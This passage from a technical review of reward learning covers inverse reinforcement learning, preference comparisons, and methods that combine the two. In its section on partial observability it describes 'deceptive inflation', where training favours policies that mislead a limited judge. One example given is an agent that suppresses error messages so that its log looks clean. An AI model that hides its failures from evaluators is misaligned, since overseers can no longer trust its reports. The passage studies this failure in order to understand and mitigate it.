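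A driving simulation shows why. The driver had to merge into a lane, and the learner had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward, so the learner gained almost nothing, 0.004 of a possible 1.386 units of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them and merged otherwise, so the learner gained 0.696 units. Boltzmann mistakes also help, because their frequency depends on how much is at stake.

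All this depends on the learner knowing the bias. Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 hurt inference far more than switching from one bias to another did. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior, as in the rug example after five crossings. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away, and the Boltzmann learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

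The model did not have to be perfect, though. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So did a learner that modelled short-sightedness as a low discount factor, even when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Chan and colleagues used simulated people throughout, because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward.

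### Goals and biases from behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions, a learner can't work out both a person's bias and their reward, however long it watches them. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p, the planner, is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R). Every possible reward is consistent with π, because for each one there is a planner that produces π.

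A person who always demonstrates A may have weights of (2, −1) and plan well, may have weights of (−2, 1) and always pick the worst trajectory by their own standards, or may want nothing and take that route out of habit. Observing them in other rooms does not distinguish the first two cases, because both produce the same behavior in every room.

Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and argue as follows:

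1. Running p on R gives π, so a program for any pair that fits the behaviour is almost a program for π. No such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Some absurd pairs need only π and a few extra lines of code. One has a reward of zero and a planner that always returns π. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
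3. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise instead of maximise also takes only a few lines. The true pair and its mirror image are about equally simple.

They also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. For instance, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone which part of that is bias.

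The conjecture is open to doubt. If the brain computes behaviour from something like a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain that reward. The true pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, including the mirror image, so simplicity still could not single it out.

A second reply, that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, fails because the two fields use their explanations differently. Physicists also explain observations with two ingredients, laws and initial conditions, and simplicity seems to serve them well even though one could invent absurd pairs there too. Any pair that fits is enough to predict a person, since all such pairs predict the same behaviour, but a robot that maximises R needs the right one. With (2, −1) it chooses A, and with (−2, 1) it chooses D.

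Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Every method in the earlier sections makes one. Assuming that β is positive, for example, rules out a person who always picks the worst trajectory. The theorem implies that such assumptions must come from outside the demonstrations, and that the data may never show that one is wrong.

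### What a learner can do

β is the easiest part of the model to correct. Demonstrations reveal only β times the reward, so estimating β separately requires a task whose reward is already known. If the person is told that A is worth 1 more than B and picks A 62% of the time, their β is about 0.5. Correcting β matters most when the learner combines several kinds of evidence, since β determines how much each counts. It does little to fix the errors caused by a wrong choice set. In the room with the old floor plan, each crossing multiplies by e^β the odds that the rug is good, so a lower β only delays the wrong conclusion.

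Learning the bias also requires tasks with known rewards, or an assumption about how far people can depart from rationality. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this with neural networks in 2019. According to Chan and colleagues, the gain over assuming Boltzmann-rationality was very limited. Shah's group attributed this to the networks being less reliable than exact planning. For now, it seems more practical to choose a plausible kind of bias from psychology and accept that its assumed strength will be somewhat wrong.

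The learner can also keep several models of the person and update the probability of each from the data. Suppose it starts with equal probability on the full choice set and on the set with only B and D. After five demonstrations of B, it is 90% sure that the person had no way round the rug. It now gives a 45% probability that the person dislikes crossing the rug, compared with below 1% for the learner with only the full choice set. A robot acting on the average reward would still cross the rug, by a narrow margin, but the learner is now uncertain enough to have a reason to ask the person to compare A with B.

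Each model added in this way also makes more rewards compatible with the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if every possible planner were included, the demonstrations would give no information about the reward. A model is worth adding only if there is independent evidence for it, for example when a floor plan may be out of date or the person has never used the controls before.

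## When the model of the person comparing is wrong

Suppose the person in the room moves to the hallway, where they can see whether the robot arrives but not how it got there. A and B now look the same to them, as they do when a camera misses the rug, so their answers split evenly. A learner that assumes they saw the whole path will infer that the rug doesn't matter, and more answers will make it more certain of this.

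With a rug weight of zero, the robot has no reason to prefer A to B and may have a reason to prefer B. If the path round the rug leads through the gap that works 70% of the time, the learned weights (2, 0) give crossing the rug a return of 2 and trying the gap an expected return of 1.4. The robot therefore crosses the rug, although the return for crossing is only 1 under the true weights.

### Judging what one cannot see

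Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from a judge who sees everything, whose unlimited noisy comparisons determine every trajectory's return up to one added constant. Lang and colleagues then let the judge see only an observation o(τ) of each trajectory τ. The judge fills in the rest with a belief B(τ′ | o), the probability they give to each trajectory τ′ that might lie behind the observation, and scores what they see by its average return:

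R_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | o(τ)) R(τ′).

A learner that ignores the judge's limited view treats R_obs as the true return. If the judge in the hallway trusts the robot to keep off the rug, R_obs is 2 for every arrival, so the learner gives B a return of 2, although its true return is 1.

Lang and colleagues prove that training can then go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the best policy because the judge overestimates it more. The term doesn't imply that the machine intends to deceive. In overjustification, the policy loses true return by doing things that make the judge underestimate it less. At least one of the two must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not the best one. The apparent return minus the true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true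 return than the best policy, so this difference is larger for it, which means that its average overestimate is higher or its average underestimate is lower.

Crossing the rug unseen is deceptive inflation. Overjustification can arise when the judge is suspicious. Suppose the judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a robot at the goal has crossed the rug, so an arrival scores 1.2. If the robot can take a detour past a camera that shows its clean path, and the detour lowers its reward by 0.5, the detour scores 1.5. Training then favours the detour, although A without it is worth 2. Lang and colleagues give examples from software installation. One agent learns to suppress error messages because the judge overrates a clean log. Another prints long logs that the user would rather not see because the judge distrusts a short one. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it fits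 the same answers.

A learner that knows what the judge saw and believed can do better, but sometimes the judge's answers still reveal too little to determine the reward. Suppose the judge in the hallway assumes a 20% chance of a crossing whether or not the robot arrives. The rug then contributes equally to both scores and cancels out, so every rug weight fits the data. In four simulated settings of the installation tasks, the standard method never found the best policy. A learner with the correct model of the judge's beliefs found it in three, but one of these successes was luck, because the data did not settle which policy was best. When the data leave no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return. But nobody can write down a real judge's beliefs about every possible trajectory, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what the judge expects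 about the features that matter.

### Summed reward or regret

Even a judge who sees a whole clip may not score it by the rewards in it. The three clips below all start at the same place, from which the best possible return is 2, and end before the robot reaches the goal.

| Clip | Reward within the clip | Best return still possible afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads round the rug towards the goal | 0 | 2 | 0 |
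| Crosses the rug, with the goal ahead | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Walks into a dead end | 0 | 0 | 2 |

By summed reward, the first and third clips tie, and the dead end beats the crossing 73% of the time. Most people would surely object to the dead end. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip departs from the best available. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip σ that runs from state s₀ to state s_T is

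regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − (R(σ) + V\*(s_T)),

where R(σ) is the reward within the clip and V\*(s) is the best return available from s. The summed-reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to R(σ), and the regret model puts negative regret in its place:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)))).

A judge who compares clips by regret picks the first clip over the dead end 88% of the time and the crossing over the dead end 73% of the time. The two models agree on whole trajectories that start in the same state, if outcomes are deterministic, because no more reward can be gained after a trajectory ends.

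When outcomes are random, regret is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, so it depends on the decisions and not on luck. In the room with the gap, a person who compares by regret prefers a robot that tried the gap and got stuck to one that crossed the rug, because trying the gap had an expected return of 1.4 and crossing the rug had 1. This answer shows a preference between gambles, which error-free comparisons by summed reward never do.

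That difference underlies the identifiability result of Knox and colleagues, who prove that unlimited comparisons by regret determine the set of optimal policies, with or without noise. Clips made only of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips that never lose show which actions are optimal in each state. Comparisons by summed reward don't guarantee this in three cases: when the judge makes no mistakes, when each clip is a single step and the discount factor is unknown, and when a task can end early. In the last case, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy, but it doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. For example, if a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal, adding 2 to every step fits the same comparisons but rewards the robot for staying away from the goal. The stronger result that Skalse and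 colleagues proved for fragments is consistent with this because it also uses comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, in which a van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They taught participants the rewards and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who understood the task. On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models assigned the actual answers geometric mean probabilities of about 54% and 57%, so the regret model fits better, but neither predicts individual answers well.

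The better fit mattered most when data were scarce. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. From about 180 comparisons on, both always did. However, the summed-reward model did worse than acting at random without a second batch of clips, which the researchers had chosen to help it. The participants also judged by rewards they had just learned, and people may judge differently by their own wishes.

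A practical drawback of regret is that it depends on V\*, so the learner has to solve or approximate a planning problem every time its reward estimate changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says that summed reward remains appealing partly because learning with it is simple.

### Treating a learned advantage as a reward

If people judge clips by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner fits total rewards of 0, −1 and −2 to the three clips. These are the negatives of the clips' regrets, or equivalently the sums of the optimal advantage A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) over their steps. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an engineer trains a policy using A\* as the reward.

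If the function is exact, maximizing it gives an optimal policy. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others have less, so the highest possible return is zero and only optimal actions achieve it. In the room, A, B, C and D get returns of 0, −1, −2 and −3, which are the true returns minus 2. Training may also be faster, because bad decisions are penalized immediately. These properties may explain why the summed-reward model has worked so well despite describing people poorly.

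A learned advantage is never exact, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether every step's value is off by the same amount. Suppose every value is too high by 0.1 and the task ends when the robot reaches the goal. Without discounting, the robot can then get a higher total by pacing the bare floor forever than by going to the goal. If every value is too low by 0.1, the robot will hurry to finish, and will cross the rug if that saves more than ten steps.

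Knox and colleagues compared this use of the advantage with the simpler rule of taking the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, one could predict which did better from whether the best loop back to the same state had a positive or negative total and whether the task called for finishing. Including clips that continue after the task has ended gives the learner a zero point to measure from, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

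The penalty for the dead end also reflects the room's layout rather than the person's preferences. If someone opens a door at the far end of the dead end, a robot that has learned the penalty may still avoid it.

For a language model, each response is a one-step clip, and standard training maximizes the score of each response without counting later turns of the conversation. This is the correct way to use an advantage function, so Knox and colleagues argue that regret justifies the existing procedure better than summed reward does.

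### Judges with mistaken beliefs

A judge can only estimate what would happen after a clip ends. A judge who wrongly believes that the dead end already has a door to the goal will rate walking into it as highly as walking round the rug. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes the judge compares clips by regret can explain this rating only by inferring a reward inside the dead end.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, avoid this by scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return,

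R(σ) + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is what the judge expects to follow, right or wrong. The learner fits r and V together. It can separate them because V enters once, at the end of the clip, while rewards accumulate at every step. It would learn that the judge expects 2 after the dead end but sees no reward in being there.

Their main theorem assumes that some reward function describes the person's preferences between whole futures, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. Under these assumptions, if r and V fit all the person's preferences between clips, then r ranks whole futures as the person does. The basic form of the theorem also requires that a clip have no permanent effect on the imagined future. A clip in which a vase breaks would violate this requirement.

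Marklund and Van Roy also work out when each learner ends up with a reward that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data.

| The person judges by | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
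| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row, since it contains summed reward as the case V = 0, but it needs more data. In a grid of 25 cells, the learner recovered the same reward from two simulated people, one of whom thought the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range. Larger values of V slowed learning further. Comparing only clips that end in the same state sped it up, because V then cancels. The experiments involved no real people, so they do not show whether bootstrapped return describes human judgement better than regret does.

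### Judges who disagree

Most datasets pool answers from many people. In a hypothetical household, 70% slightly prefer the short path across the rug (B), by 0.1, and 30% prefer a clean rug (A), by 3. Everyone answers without mistakes, so B beats A in 70% of comparisons. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model converts the size of this majority into a strength of preference, making B better by log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. Averaged over the household, however, A is better by 0.83.

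*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the answers but is missing from the learner's input, such as who answered, which instructions they followed or what mood they were in. The paper proves that if the data cover all pairs equally, the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking agrees with average utility when the hidden context adds the same kind of variation to every option. In general, though, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone.

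Borda count can rank the majority's favourite second. Suppose trajectory A goes round the rug and B crosses it, and 60% of the household rank the trajectories A, B, C. The other 40% worry about a dog that sleeps beside the path round the rug, and rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average score is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C always, so its average is 0.7 and the robot crosses the rug. If the learner had never asked about C, A would have won. The majority could also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which lowers B's score to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport in this way.

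Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of one number. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a spread s, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share of the total variation that comes from differences between the means, r², shows how much the visible features explain. The method can detect disagreement, but it cannot tell whether the spread comes from several people or from one person who wavers.

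They tested it on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. This version's r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so it detected the conflict even though it was not given the instructions for each pair. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the method learns a probability for each of several utility levels. It favored the harmful answer for 32% of the prompts when they compared average scores, but for only 13% when they compared pessimistic scores, taken from the bottom 1% of each distribution. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.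 The gain therefore came from caution about contested answers, which the ordinary model cannot identify.

### Preferences that no single score can rank

Now suppose a third of the household ranks the trajectories A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. A beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. Each person is consistent, but the pooled answers form a cycle. No reward function can fit these answers exactly, because each of the three reward differences would have to be log 2, for a total of 3 log 2, while differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

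Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with the features that a reward model can distinguish. Let p be the share of people who prefer one option in a pair, and p̃ the average of that share over all pairs that look the same to the model. They split the model's avoidable loss exactly into two parts:

avoidable loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(R₁ − R₂))].

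The first part is the information that the representation discards, and the second is what no single score can fit in the information that remains. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes more cycles in the preferences.

If the representation records only whether the robot crossed the rug, A and C are indistinguishable, every p̃ is ½, and a constant reward fits perfectly. The first part of the loss is then 0.057 per pair and the second is zero. If the representation distinguishes all three trajectories, the first part is zero, but the best reward is still constant, so the second part is 0.057 and the total is unchanged.

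Dong and colleagues conclude that both the poorest and the richest representation can be suboptimal. In their experiments on simulated choices, joke ratings and sushi rankings, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But when each representation only adds detail to the one before, a reward model can ignore the addition, so the best achievable fit cannot get worse. Any rise in total loss must then come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the reward. The result is more convincing as a way to diagnose error, because a larger network will not remove the remaining error if it comes from cyclic preferences.

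Models that score pairs directly can represent a cycle of preferences. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), early versions needed computation that grew with the square of the number of candidates. These models also don't determine which trajectory the robot should choose when each one loses to another.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

People are often more reliable at comparing than at steering, so a single β for both is wrong for at least one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used tasks with known rewards to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback.

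Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. If the person wrongly picks B over A, the learner's odds that they like crossing the rug rise by a factor of e^β, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 when the true value is 1 will get such an answer 27% of the time and treat it as almost certainly correct. A learner that assumes too low a value mainly needs more answers.

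β also affects which question is worth asking. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave more information when people were reliable and comparisons gave more when they were not, even with the same β for both. This cannot happen in the original room, where one demonstration is worth a comparison about the goal plus one about the rug. Add 100 ways of wandering about that never touch the rug or reach the goal, and it does. At β = 1, the person now wanders in 91% of demonstrations. For a learner that starts with the four weight vectors (±2, ±1) equally likely, a demonstration is worth 0.10 bits on average and a comparison of A with C still 0.47. At β = 5, the demonstration is worth about 1.7 bits, more than any single comparison can provide.

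In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost without error. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. However, when simulated demonstrators were biased, fitting β helped with short-sightedness but not with excessive optimism.

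### Robustness of the two kinds of evidence side by side

| Error | Effect on demonstrations | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Learner sets β too high | It trusts mistakes too much | The same |
| People want different things | Weights reflect the size of each group | The same |
| Person cannot see the rug | Rug weight goes to zero | The same, and training can exploit it |
| Person is wrong about how the room works | A bad route looks like a preference | Distorts judgements of clips, but a whole trajectory shows the result |
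| Learner is wrong about the available options | Can reverse the preference | Avoidable, since the learner chose the pair |
| Person cannot do the task | Looks like indifference to the goal | Does not matter if they can recognise success |
| Learner is wrong about how people score clips | Does not arise | Can reward pacing or stopping early |

Errors that affect both methods can be equally large. If the divided household gave 100 demonstrations, 70 of B and 30 of A, maximum entropy IRL would infer the same rug weight of 0.85 as the comparisons did. A blind spot is more dangerous with comparisons when the clips come from the policy in training, because each round of answers rewards whatever the judge failed to notice. Learning from demonstrations is more vulnerable to errors about what the person could have done, as in the room with the old floor plan.

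Two studies apply the same kind of error to demonstrations and comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues simulated the same biases in both to test ways of setting β, not to rank the two kinds of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) added noise of comparable scale to six kinds of simulated feedback. In two tasks with simulated walking robots, noise sharply reduced the correlation between the true reward and the reward learned from comparisons. For rewards learned from demonstrations, the correlation was lower without noise, but noise reduced it less.

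This is weak evidence that demonstrations are more robust. In training, Metz and colleagues treated each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with random behaviour, and an expert's demonstration usually still beats random behaviour after some noise is added. The correlation was also a poor indicator of how well the trained robots performed. Finally, the noise had to be added differently, to the rewards behind each answer for comparisons and to the recorded states and actions for demonstrations. Errors in judging videos and errors in controlling a robot have no common unit, so the choice of what counts as equal noise partly determines which kind of evidence looks more robust.

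## Experiments in games and robotics, and ways to combine both kinds of evidence

Suppose the person in the room first demonstrates A, the path round the rug, and then answers questions about other paths. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of both kinds of evidence, so the learner can use the demonstration to choose which questions are still worth asking. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) introduced DemPref, a method of this kind for robots, in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) improved how it chooses questions in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

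### A prior from demonstrations

DemPref assumes a reward that is linear in known features, with a weight vector w of length at most 1. At first, every such vector is equally likely. After L demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_L, the learner's belief is

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D w · Σ Φ(τᵢ)) P(w),

where β_D measures how reliably the person demonstrates. The person then answers questions, each of which shows a set Q of trajectories, usually two. If they pick q, the belief becomes

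b₁(w) ∝ P(q | Q, w) b₀(w),

and so on for later answers, with P(q | Q, w) given by the Boltzmann formula.

DemPref's formula for b₀ is a shortcut that leaves out the denominator Z(w), which depends on the weights. As a result, the learner learns nothing from the features that a demonstration lacks. In the room, A never touches the rug. If the four weight vectors (±2, ±1) are equally likely at first, one demonstration of A gives (2, −1) and (2, 1) a probability of 49% each under the shortcut, compared with 64% and 24% under the full formula. As demonstrations of A accumulate, a learner that considers every weight vector of length at most 1 settles on (1, 0), which describes a person who does not care about the rug, and the comparisons then have to correct this.

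### Choosing the next question

The first version of DemPref chose questions by volume removal, which selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict by maximising 1 − Σ p(q)², where p(q) is the predicted probability of answer q. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score, since each answer has a probability of 1/2. A less extreme example is a self-driving car that has to learn whether to merge at 20 or 30 mph but asks the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph.

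Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the expected information gain,

I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | w, Q)],

where H is entropy in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the answer would remain if the learner knew the weights, averaged over its current belief. A good question is therefore one that the learner cannot predict but the person can answer reliably. Showing A twice scores 1 − 1 = 0.

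In the room, when the four weight vectors are equally likely, comparing A with C is among the best questions and gains 0.47 bits. After one demonstration of A, a learner using the full formula is already 88% sure that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, so the same question gains only 0.21 bits. The best question is then comparing A with D, which also involves the rug and gains 0.24 bits.

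The learner can also give each question a penalty, for example for the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. If the penalty is 0.25 bits per question in the room example, the learner stops right after the demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal, because more evidence never increases, on average, the expected information from the best next question.

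With 100 simulated people in each of four tasks, information gain found the true weights faster than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also compared the two methods with real people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a physical robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

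### How many comparisons a demonstration replaces

Palan and colleagues measured the benefit of a demonstration in simulations of three tasks, which were driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. A planner that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations, and a simulated person made the comparisons. One demonstration and ten comparisons brought the learner as close to the true reward weights as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. The demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons, depending on the task.

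Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one, and in the reaching task they were worse. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for the arm. Omitting Z(w) could have had the same effect even with perfect demonstrations, because the omission distorts the learner's belief and each demonstration makes the learner more confident in it.

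They also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in the next question and replacing it with any new trajectory the person preferred. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. Starting from the worst of 100 generated demonstrations, ten such questions were as effective as about 20 ordinary ones in the landing task and well over 25 in the driving task. Part of the gain may come from the extra option in each question.

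Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations should come before preference questions. An unprompted demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can choose better questions after seeing it. The proof is sound for a single question, but for several it assumes that picking the best question at each step also gives the best sequence, which they say is not guaranteed.

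In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. The theorem also doesn't cover demonstrations that the learner asks for. If the learner can choose the room in which the person demonstrates, it may do better to ask a few questions first and then pick the most informative room.

### A study with a physical robot arm

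Palan and colleagues had fifteen people who were new to the system train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with Bayesian IRL, giving five demonstrations by steering the gripper from a keyboard, and once with DemPref, giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. The researchers chose these amounts because they brought a simulated learner about equally close to the true reward weights, so the two conditions were roughly matched in information but not in number of queries or time.

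The participants then watched the arm work in a changed setting. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled with the controls. The IRL robot often gave too much weight to avoiding the block, and when the block stood closer to the arm than in training, it sometimes didn't reach for the goal. If the IRL system used the same shortcut formula as DemPref, the missing Z(w) may have contributed to this. The gripper's average distance from the block is positive in every demonstration, so the formula raises the weight on distance even when the person steers close to the block.

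The study shows that replacing four awkward demonstrations with 15 comparisons was worthwhile on this robot. No group used comparisons alone, so we can't tell whether the remaining demonstration helped.

### Choosing questions for a neural network

To compute the information gain, the learner needs a sample of reward functions from its current belief. This is easy with four weights but hard with a neural network that has thousands. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem to 200 dimensions. They first train the network on a small set of answers and record the main directions in which its parameters θ move. These directions form a matrix M, and they then consider only networks of the form

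θ = M z + θ\*,

where θ\* is the network after the initial training and z has 200 entries. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, updates a normal distribution over z after every answer. The learner can draw as many reward functions from it as it needs.

Zhou and Biyik compared their method with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 control tasks. Each method received 60 simulated answers and no demonstrations. Theirs predicted held-out answers as well as or better than the others, and it ran about five times as fast as training an ensemble of networks. Christiano and colleagues had found that choosing pairs by disagreement within an ensemble sometimes hurt performance. In Zhou and Biyik's study, information gain was the only criterion for choosing questions under which all five methods did at least as well as with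 random questions.

The better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on rewards from each of the five methods performed about equally well, and either matched policies trained on the true reward or did slightly worse. When the labels came from crowd workers, who had different preferences, none of the methods predicted the answers well.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

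*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had already combined demonstrations with comparisons to train neural networks. The policy first learned to imitate human play. A reward model then learned from comparisons between clips of the policy playing, and the policy trained on the reward model's output. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and exceeded human performance in two, without using the game's score as a reward.

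Demonstrations helped most in games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Comparisons alone achieve little in these games because a random policy almost never does anything worth preferring. Adding comparisons to demonstrations also helped, but the combined method received more feedback than imitation alone, so this result doesn't show that comparisons are the best use of a fixed amount of human effort.

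### Doing better than the demonstrator

If a person can rank their own demonstrations, the learner can do better than all of them. Suppose the person in the room steers badly and produces only B, C and D. A robot that copies the best of these, B, will cross the rug. But if the person also ranks them B, C, D from best to worst, then preferring C to D implies w_rug ≤ 0, and preferring B to C implies w_goal + w_rug ≥ 0. Under any weights that satisfy both, A is at least as good as the other three, and under the true weights it is strictly better, so the robot can learn to take A even though the person never demonstrated it.

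Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues scaled this up to neural networks in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). They cut clips from ranked demonstrations, assumed that clips from higher-ranked demonstrations were better, and trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. On Atari games and simulated robots, policies trained on the learned reward often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

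This works only if whatever improves from the worse demonstrations to the better ones can improve further. If the reward favours slowness because the better demonstrations happened to be slower, the policy will be slower than any of them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) point out in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that the ranking also leaves out how the demonstrations compare with everything else the robot could do.

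Their own method, LEOPARD, adds that information by ranking every good demonstration above all the policy's own attempts, and every deliberately bad one below them. It treats each trajectory τ as a choice from a set that contains τ and the recorded trajectories ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / (exp(β R(τ)) + Σ exp(β R(τ′))),

where the sum runs over those lower-ranked trajectories. This avoids the sum over all possible trajectories in maximum entropy IRL. Comparisons fit the same formula, with one trajectory in the sum. The drawback is that the policy's attempts count as worse even when they are better. If the person demonstrated B and the robot later discovers A, LEOPARD treats A as inferior to B.

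### Demonstrations, comparisons or half of each

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments with 16 runs each, using only simulated feedback. They set the amounts so that each kind of feedback alone would do moderately well, and gave the mixed condition half of each. The budgets were therefore not equal in queries or in time. The table shows the final true reward, with the number of comparisons or demonstrations in brackets.

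| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, a running robot | 4,960 (512) | 5,020 (8) | 5,650 (256 + 4) |
| Cliff Walking | −252 (128) | 580 (4) | 670 (64 + 2) |
| Lunar Lander | −163 (512) | −34 (8) | −140 (256 + 4) |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 1,510 (1,024) | 3,000 (8) | 2,630 (512 + 4) |

The mixture did best in two tasks, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores. Demonstrations alone did best in the other two. The mixture was never the worst choice, which is a reason to use it when nobody knows in advance which kind of feedback suits the task.

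LEOPARD also beat the usual sequence of IRL followed by comparisons by a wide margin in every task, scoring 5,650 against 1,540 on Half Cheetah, for instance. But that sequence was a weak baseline, because in all four tasks it did worse than the same IRL method with twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons.

### More kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of simulated feedback, with 10,000 items of each. The kinds were comparisons, demonstrations, ratings, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. The two kinds based on groups generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best on a swimming robot. But each description gave a group's average true reward, which a real person could hardly supply. Averaging six reward models, each trained on one kind of feedback, matched the best single kind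 on one running robot but was no better than the average single kind on a walking robot.

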